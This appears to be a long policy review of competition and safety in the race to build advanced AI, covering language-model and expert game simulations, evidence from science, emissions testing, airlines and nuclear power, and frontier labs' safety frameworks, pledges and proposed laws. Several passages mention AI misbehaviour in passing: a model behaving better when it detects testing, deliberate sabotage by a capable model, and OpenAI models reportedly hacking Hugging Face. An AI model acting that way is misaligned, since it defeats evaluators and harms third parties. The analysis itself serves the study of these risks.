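But the effects in contests vary with the rules, the players' gender and whether they have recently won or lost. The risky option in a typical contest also makes a player's performance less certain, whereas Unsafe play in the race game speeds a company up for certain but puts its winnings in danger. Zizzo ran a repeated patent race in the laboratory in 2002, but Fernández Domingos and Han say that few such studies have combined a risky choice that brings faster progress with a danger that builds up over time.

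### Language models as players

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven AI language models play the same two-player game. In the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

Individual models were also much more uniform than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players, while nearly every game by Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell into two. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. The human players had been expected to respond to risk in roughly this way, but they did not.

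In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% of the time when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position. Adding competitors did not steadily increase Unsafe play by either model. However, the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is a poor test of Gan's prediction that a race with more labs is more dangerous.

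When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive in the instructions as very willing to take risks, instead of very unwilling, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, attitude to risk, as measured by a gamble, had almost no correlation with Unsafe play (about −0.02). The two results are not directly comparable, because the models were told how to play, whereas a gamble is only weak evidence of what a person is like.

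It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for people in studies of the race.

*AGI multi agent alignment simulation*, a small project posted on the EA Forum, had AI agents act out a race to AGI and found that they cooperated more when they exchanged more messages. But its agents always told the truth about what they were doing, which makes cooperation much easier than it would be among companies that can keep secrets.

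### Experts acting out the race

Deception is common when people play the role of AI companies. Gruetzemacher (2025) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Many of the players already knew about AI safety. The teams invest in research, negotiate, spy on each other and try to build AI powerful enough to transform society. If a team deploys such a system, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

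Companies in these games usually spent most of their resources on capabilities. They told everyone that safety was important, but either ignored it until the end or tried to get governments to share the cost. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the option to wait, but no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern.

This includes teams that were in front, which counts against the argument that a lead makes room for safety. Their lead was often not secure. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, so waiting would have given rivals more time to attack. A commercial rival is unlikely to launch a cyberattack, but it can hire away staff or release a competing product first.

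Agreements to slow down were rare. When the teams signed one, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated.

These games have no control group, and the researchers ran them themselves, so nobody can tell how much the rules produced the results. The exercise gives players goals that reward winning the race. Teams also tended to deploy on the final turn, when no later turn remained in which they could benefit from waiting. Fernández Domingos and Han avoided this problem by ending their race at random. Players were also acting as they thought a company would, so the games partly reflect what informed people expect from AI companies.

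The AI Futures Project runs a similar exercise based on its own forecast of rapid progress. Adler describes one session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people took part, and each half-hour round stood for a few months. One person played the US President, another played the whole AI safety community, and Adler played the AI, whose values depended on a roll of the dice. A session like this lets people rehearse decisions they may one day have to make. To measure what makes players slow down, the organisers would have to run the exercise many times and change one rule at a time.

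## What data from other industries show about competition and safety

People playing the race in an experiment have little at stake, while scientists, garage owners and airline managers risk their careers and businesses. Researchers have studied how carefully these professionals work under different amounts of competition. Competition made people less careful in some of these fields, but apparently not in others.

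### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether this makes scientists rush. Biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records dates and a score for how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used these records to measure speed and quality for about 20,000 structures.

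Some proteins attract more competition because they matter more to medicine or later research. Hill and Stein used what scientists would have known about each protein beforehand to predict how often other papers would cite the result. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising proteins were about 60% more likely to end up in a race between teams. A typical less promising protein took about 1.8 years from data collection to deposit, and scientists finished the more promising ones two and a half months sooner. The results for the more promising proteins were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

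Promising proteins might be harder to solve, which could also explain their lower quality. To check, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures and who publish papers on only about a fifth of them. In these groups, quality also fell as proteins became more promising, but much less steeply than in other groups. The difference between the two slopes suggests that competition lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work by over four months. The true effect may be larger, since the publicly funded groups may also compete slightly.

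Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists how long they would spend on an imaginary project. They told some that a rival team was probably doing the same work and others that probably nobody was. Those with a rival expected to take 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. The biologists with a rival also planned slightly fewer checks, and cut back most on repeating key experiments and running extra ones. Over 8,000 researchers in other sciences gave broadly similar answers.

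In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist keeps working as long as the value another month adds to the result exceeds the expected loss from the risk of coming second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another month adds 2% to the value of the work but brings a 3% chance that a rival publishes first. If coming second destroys 30% of the value, the expected loss is 0.9%, so the scientist keeps working. If it destroys all of the value, the expected loss is 3%, so the scientist publishes now.

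Real scientists who lose a race still keep much of the reward. In a separate study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that losing made a team only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, though winners received more attention. So competition can lead people to cut corners even when the loser still gains a lot.

Later teams solved the structures of many of the same proteins again and recovered about three quarters of the lost quality. But they usually had to start from scratch, at about $120,000 per structure, which was more expensive than having the first team take its time. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971.

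### Inspectors whose customers want a pass

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can compete by being lenient. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back the next year, and may take profitable repair work elsewhere.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million car tests from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They found that, allowing for a car's age, model and mileage, each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars fail, this means roughly one in 80 cars that would otherwise fail passes instead. The first nearby rival has about three times the average effect.

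The best evidence that this is cheating is that competition raised pass rates mainly for cars whose tests are easier to fake. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets some of the computer's self-checks, which take many miles of driving to complete. The test allows two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so erasing the codes works better on the older cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones.

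Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 stations that test only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations fell by about 0.8 points for each additional station nearby, a much larger change than the rise at ordinary garages, so areas with many stations may differ from others in ways the analysis doesn't capture. The comparison between older and newer cars is more convincing because it doesn't depend on comparing different kinds of station.

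Each nearby rival raised the pass rates of new garages about four times as much as those of established garages. Two in five new garages closed within a year, so many were struggling to stay in business. Their stronger response to competition fits the laboratory contests in which people took more risks when they were unlikely to win.

The state revoked or suspended the licences of 175 stations in 2010, but its policing was evidently not enough to stop competition from corrupting the tests. An auditor chosen by the AI company it audits is in a similar position to these stations, because it may lose the client if it is strict.

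Manufacturers face the same temptation. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that measured competition in two ways: by each carmaker's share of the market, and by how many similar models a buyer could choose instead. The researchers found more cheating on emissions where competition was fiercer. Volkswagen had installed devices that guessed when a laboratory was testing the car and changed how it ran, so the researchers relied on measurements made outside the laboratory. (AI developers have a comparable problem if a model behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it.)

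### Airlines with thin profits

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether the profit margins of 35 large American airlines in one year predicted their accidents in the next, using data from 1957 to 1986. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

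This basic result just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. It is stronger when Rose compares each airline with its own record in other years, so it is unlikely to arise only because well-run airlines are both safer and more profitable.

The link between profits and safety was strongest in smaller airlines. Rose also examined reports from 1981 to 1986 of incidents, which are hazardous events that fall short of an accident. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4–8% fewer incidents, while among the largest, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money for safety, or that regulators may give them less freedom to cut back on safety.

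Strong competition doesn't always mean low profit. In 1978 the United States began to let airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes, which exposed them to much more competition. Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. According to the Cato Institute's *Airline Safety Debate*, fatal accidents averaged 6.3 a year before deregulation and 3.8 after it. Accident rates had already been falling for decades as technology improved, so the drop doesn't show that competition made flying safer. Airlines' safety rules also stayed in force when the controls on fares ended. This history suggests that competition is most dangerous when it leaves a company short of money, and that a strong safety regulator can limit the damage.

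Airlines also have their own financial reasons to avoid crashes. A crash can destroy an expensive aircraft and raise the airline's insurance premiums, and crews may demand higher wages to work for an unsafe company. Customers put less direct pressure on airlines. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, calls safety arguably the most important quality of air travel, yet finds that airlines rarely compete on it openly. He attributes this to market failures. One obvious difficulty is that passengers can't tell a slightly safer airline from a slightly less safe one.

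### Nuclear plants after deregulation

From the late 1990s, about half of America's nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved under the new owners.

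In an article about the research, Hausman reports fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation exposure among workers. The reactors also produced considerably more electricity over the same period, which one might expect to cause more accidents. The estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare, and Hausman concludes more cautiously in the article that safety did not worsen and may have improved.

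Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on malfunctions. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms. The evidence that competition made reactors safer is therefore disputed, but neither side reports the decline in safety that policymakers had feared.

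Hausman's explanation is that a reactor is very profitable while it runs and earns nothing while it is shut down. Under the old rules, utilities could recover their costs through regulated prices, so an outage hurt them less. The new owners had a strong reason to prevent the faults that stop a reactor, so careful maintenance helped them produce more. But a waiting period or a delayed training run makes an AI developer produce less, at least for a while.

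Hausman adds that the explanation depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and that limited liability gives owners too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. A plant that is about to close permanently may also skip repairs, since it has no future profits to protect.

### Two safeguards that spread through the nuclear industry

Nuclear reactors also had to pass a safety review, which took time. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power. *Book review*, a review of a history of the industry, explains that the regulators had no past accidents to learn from. They imagined the worst realistic accident and asked designers to prove that their reactors could cope with it. Every builder needed a licence, so no company could get ahead by skipping the review.

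*Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors with longer reviews before licensing had fewer reportable safety events in operation. This is the closest parallel here to a safeguard that slows AI development, and it suggests that time spent on scrutiny can make later operation safer. The result holds with many controls, but the delays were not randomly assigned. The reactors that waited longest might have differed in other ways, and their reviews might have been more thorough, so the wait itself may have contributed little. State governments also affected the wait for a licence, which was 9% longer with a one-standard-deviation increase in their participation.

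The second safeguard followed an accident in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, and *Nuclear Transition*, a law review article, describes its main consequences as financial. Later that year the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced teams to inspect each member's plants and grade how well they are run. Operators accepted these inspections, and the work of fixing the problems inspectors found, on top of what the government already required.

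Several things made this possible. After Three Mile Island, each company knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country. The industry's mutual insurer considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums, so a badly run plant pays more. A government regulator could also act against a plant that ignored the institute. The utilities were barely competing at the time, because most had a local monopoly and could pass on their costs to customers. A company could therefore share its methods or shut a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a rival.

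A regulator imposed the first safeguard before any serious accident had occurred. The second was formally voluntary, but it followed a frightening accident and had the backing of an insurer and a regulator. Neither spread through a race to the top, in which rivals choose to copy a careful leader.

### When competition erodes care

The results differ partly because of who can see careless work, who is harmed by it, and what a company loses by being careful.

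| Field | Who sees careless work | Who bears most of the harm | Effect of extra care on the competitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein structures | Other scientists, after publication | Scientists who need a better structure | Risks losing credit for being first |
| Emissions tests | The garage, and sometimes the state | People who breathe the air | Loses customers |
| Airlines | Regulators, more than passengers | Passengers, crews and the airline | Costs money, which weak airlines lack |
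| Nuclear plants | The owner and the regulator | The owner in a minor failure, the public in a disaster | Prevents costly shutdowns |

Anyone can look up the quality scores in the Protein Data Bank, but biologists still rushed their work because being first mattered more to them than a better score. Publishing safety test results may therefore do little to slow AI companies unless customers, investors or regulators act on them.

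The last column matters more. Competition can even encourage care when carelessness quickly costs a company money, as it does when a reactor shuts down, but it erodes care when being careful means losing customers or credit and the harm falls on others. By this reasoning, an AI company under competitive pressure would probably still fix faults that make its product unreliable, since customers notice those. It would probably be much more tempted to shorten a long test for a danger that no customer has ever experienced.

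### How far the comparison reaches AI

Rose's estimate is based on about 980 accidents over 726 airline-years (one airline operating for one year), but it is still imprecise. Observing five frontier developers for five years would provide only 25 company-years of data. Even if they had accidents as often as those airlines did, there would be only about 34 accidents, and the margin of error would be more than five times as wide. Researchers could not detect an effect as large as the one Rose found.

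Researchers could count smaller AI failures instead, as Hausman counted fires and malfunctions. Hausman had to assume that plants with fewer minor events were also less likely to have a disaster. This assumption is harder to defend for AI, because a model's everyday mistakes may have quite different causes from deliberate sabotage by a much more capable model. A company could reduce everyday mistakes without making sabotage any less likely.

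AI companies may also have more to lose by finishing second. A scooped biologist usually publishes anyway, and a garage that loses one customer has others. If the first company to build a much more powerful AI gained a lasting advantage, the pressure to hurry would be stronger than in any of these fields. If companies can keep catching up with one another, as they have so far, the data on biologists may be a reasonable guide to that pressure. But biologists can redo a rushed protein structure for $120,000, whereas a catastrophe caused by an AI system may be irreversible.

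The other big difference is that airlines and nuclear plants already had safety regulators that could ground aircraft or close reactors when price competition arrived, so we can learn little from their records about competition without such a regulator. New York's garages had a regulator too, but it couldn't reliably tell an honest pass from a false one. AI regulators would need the power to stop an unsafe model and tests that a company can't easily fake. They could start work before they had learned from a disaster what to look for, as the early nuclear regulators did.

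## What companies have promised, and the exceptions they wrote in

Airlines and reactor owners answer to regulators that can stop them operating, but frontier AI developers still largely make their own rules for severe risks. Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, admits this in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Companies publish these rules as safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the protections a model needs once it has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these frameworks. Companies write the frameworks before knowing how expensive they will be to follow, so the exceptions can show where a company expects competition to hurt it.

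### How Anthropic's promise to halt changed

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. In a later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the total risk. To use this exception, the company would have had to admit how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to act.

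By early 2026 Anthropic was getting close to one of its thresholds. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this its most significant update yet. (The timing may be a coincidence, since a rewrite on that scale probably takes months.)

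Anthropic gives its reason in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

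Anthropic now separates the safety measures it will take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The two sets differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic thinks every developer of such models should make a strong argument that even the best-resourced states could not steal or misuse them. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' alignment, and publish the results for outside review.

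Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any developer's safety promises. The critics have a point, because a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do under pressure, and it has now seen Anthropic rewrite a promise that competition might have made hard to keep. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm's restraint slows its competitors only if they can rely on it. But Anthropic changed the policy openly, before any rival had forced it to, and a promise that nobody expects a company to keep in a close race has little value either.

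### When Anthropic would still wait

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay apply only to models it calls "highly capable". These are models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that appear to have doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years' worth happens in one. If the effective computing power behind AI normally multiplied by 9 in a year, it would multiply by 81 in a year at the doubled pace.

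This threshold may be close. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. But the policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even faster acceleration, and Anthropic has found the threshold hard to define. It changed the wording in April and again in July. Under the July wording, steady progress does not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help.

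Under the first promise, if Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The delay will last only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The leading developer in Armstrong and colleagues' analysis behaves in much the same way, using its lead to be safer and stopping when the lead runs out.

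The second promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their safeguards, and delay its own work until it can, just as a player in a stag hunt cooperates when confident that the others will.

Neither promise covers a close race with one careless rival, the situation in which a safeguard that slows development is hardest to adopt. Amodei says the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

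A third commitment covers safeguards that rivals invent. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but it "will not necessarily delay" its work. Anthropic therefore has not promised to copy a rival's waiting period, even though it talks about a race to the top more than any other company does.

Anthropic makes it harder to use its rivals as an excuse. If it goes ahead largely because others pose the same danger anyway, the risk report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. Ordinary risk reports need approval only from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

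### Exceptions at OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model that reaches the "High" danger level. If a model reaches the top level, "Critical", OpenAI has pledged to pause development until it can build better controls, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, decide whether to accept the safety staff's recommendations. Several outside experts thought OpenAI may have crossed the Critical threshold in July 2026, when its models hacked Hugging Face. At the end of that month, the company had not confirmed whether it had.

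Under the revision, OpenAI also "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It promises to first confirm rigorously that the situation has changed and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective." Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. Still, the clause is fairly narrow, because a rival has to release a system before it applies. OpenAI couldn't use it merely because a competitor was getting ahead in the laboratory.

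Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without further protection may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets out how Google would respond to each. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. In the February 2025 version, Google described some of the protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. This exception was broader than OpenAI's, because it could apply even if no rival had released anything dangerous.

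Meta put its exception into a definition. In the framework it published in February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, if it couldn't reduce that risk. But if a competitor has already released a model that can do the same, Meta's model no longer enables the attack uniquely, so Meta could continue without invoking a special clause or announcing an exception.

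### When every company has an exception

An exception that lets a company drop safeguards when a rival lacks them makes most sense for misuse. Suppose 100 people want an AI model's help to build a weapon, and two companies have equally capable models. If both companies use strong filters, one of the 100 gets help. If the first company drops its filters, all 100 can get help there. The second company's filters then no longer stop anyone, so dropping them would add almost nothing to the danger.

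Once both companies have dropped their filters, neither can reduce the danger by restoring its own alone, because the 100 people would use the other model. Each company can still truthfully say that its own choice makes no difference, even though the danger is 100 times what it was.

Exceptions also spread one company's lapse to the others. Suppose each of five companies has a 5% chance of letting its safeguards lapse in a given year for reasons of its own. If all five also loosen their safeguards whenever another company lapses, each company's chance of having inadequate safeguards rises from 5% to 23%, the chance that at least one of the five lapses (1 − 0.95⁵). If only one company has such an exception, only that company's chance rises. A regulator might therefore reasonably tolerate the exception in one framework but object if all five included it.

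The argument is much weaker for the risk that a company loses control of its own model. A rival's dangerous system doesn't make the company's own system less dangerous. If each of two systems has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, running both carries a 19% risk. When Anthropic applies the argument to this kind of risk, it relies on a different claim, that a company which falls behind can no longer do useful safety research or influence others. That may be true, but the company is badly placed to judge its own future usefulness impartially.

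OpenAI's conditions limit the damage, since a company that always stays more protective than its worst rival can't weaken its safeguards to that rival's level. But the worst rival's safeguards still determine how far everyone else may weaken theirs. An exception would be safer if an outside body decided when it applied and the company had to restore its safeguards once the rival improved.

### The petition and the chief executives

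On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools needed for a slowdown, in case the world wants one, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

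Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces the text and an early count of signatures.

| Company | Signers | Approximate share of staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The signers are a small minority, and people who worry about AI were presumably more likely to sign. But they include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who know how their companies make decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI helped shape its wording. That is a reason for some caution, because the belief that no company can slow down alone is convenient for companies, since it moves the responsibility to governments. The petition is good evidence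 that senior people at these companies feel competitive pressure, but weaker evidence that they couldn't resist it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, called the petition decent by 2024 standards but complained that it softened the danger. Mowshowitz thinks the petition was deliberately vague, and that this was worthwhile because people who disagree about the size of the risk could all sign.

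The chief executives went further in September. On Saturday the 12th, Amodei published his call for pacing, and within nine hours the heads of the other large developers had responded. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) collects their replies. Musk, whose company had kept out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis said the direction was correct but "the details need working through". None of the replies contained a date, a limit or a promise to stop anything. According to *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala), Altman soon added that pacing does not mean stopping.

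### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI gave some of the details on 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its 14-day wait. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

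OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and works for models of very different strengths, but companies would have to agree on the test text and keep it out of their training data. It could also fail to reflect some dangers, because training a model to use tools or break into computers may make it much more dangerous without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

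Altman and Brockman argue that careful companies need shared rules so that they are not left behind. They say OpenAI learned this when it paused some of its work in September "at a real competitive cost". But they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Until someone settles those questions, each company can still decide for itself whether its safeguards are good enough.

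### Are the companies asking for their own benefit?

Many people doubt the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they regulate. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests several ways a slowdown could help the leading companies. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese rivals from catching up. A voluntary slowdown might also head off stricter laws, such as a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban artificial superintelligence. The companies could also use the time to earn back the enormous sums they have spent on their models.

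A shortage of computing power is another possible motive. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position loses less than usual by slowing its research, since it can use the freed chips to serve paying customers. It loses even less if its rivals have to slow down too.

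These suspicions are reasonable, but some fit the facts better than others. METR's finding that Anthropic is speeding up seems to contradict EconoTimes's suggestion that a safety pause could be a convenient excuse for models that have stopped improving. OpenAI's interest in common rules also predates its shortage in September. In November 2025 it was already urging frontier developers to agree on shared safety principles and asking whether the whole field should slow down before AI could improve itself.

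The details of the companies' requests are more informative. A company that wanted light, uniform regulation would probably want a federal law that stopped states from passing stricter ones. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei instead thinks states should mostly be free to go further than a federal law, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. Lehane wants strict rules to apply only to the few companies with the most capable models, which would spare small rivals the expense. He also announced OpenAI's support for four California bills, some of which the company had not endorsed before. The export controls are harder to defend against the charge of self-interest, because Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, whatever its reasons for wanting that.

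A rule can serve both a company and the public. Both developers in the earlier prisoner's dilemma would support a rule requiring the safeguard out of pure self-interest, and the public would be safer too. As in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a common rule removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, so a company's eagerness for a rule is little evidence of whether the rule is good. Better tests are whether the rule makes every company wait and whether anyone can check that they do.

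### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The closest thing to a common rule so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. (The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.) Reuters reported the first deadlines in early December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

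The Accord is voluntary, and these first steps require money and staff but little time. An auditor can reveal that a company has skipped a safeguard, but can't report a broken promise to wait before using a new model if the company never made one.

Congress could make companies wait. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

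| Measure | Main requirements | Binding now? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House Accord | Safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 | No, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | No, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | No, not law |
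| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | No, not law |

The MONITOR Act would remove much of the commercial disadvantage of long testing before release, because every company would need approval. But requiring approval for release would not by itself control how a company uses a model internally, which is what Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts. Only the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit the speed of progress. It comes closest to what Amodei wants from legislation, which includes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing.

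Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, which means July 2028 if it became law in January 2027. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts for the full automation of AI research run from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, so the limits could arrive after the period they are meant to slow. Passage by January is also very unlikely, because the draft has one Republican backer and any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January has to start again. Amodei foresaw this problem in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

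The government can sometimes restrict AI models without a new law. In the summer of 2026, Nolan reports, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. Those decisions were binding, but the government made them case by case under few published rules, so a company couldn't count on its rivals being treated the same way.

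### Why the companies can't simply agree among themselves

If the companies all want to slow down and Congress takes too long to act, they could sign a contract to do it themselves, but American competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile when competitors agree to limit what they produce. A promise among rivals to delay their next models could closely resemble such an agreement.

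AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety's sake might not be able to use that motive as a defence under US antitrust law. Engineers made a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which concerned a rule that stopped them from bidding against one another on price. They argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this justification, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and anyone who thought it harmful should take the matter to Congress.

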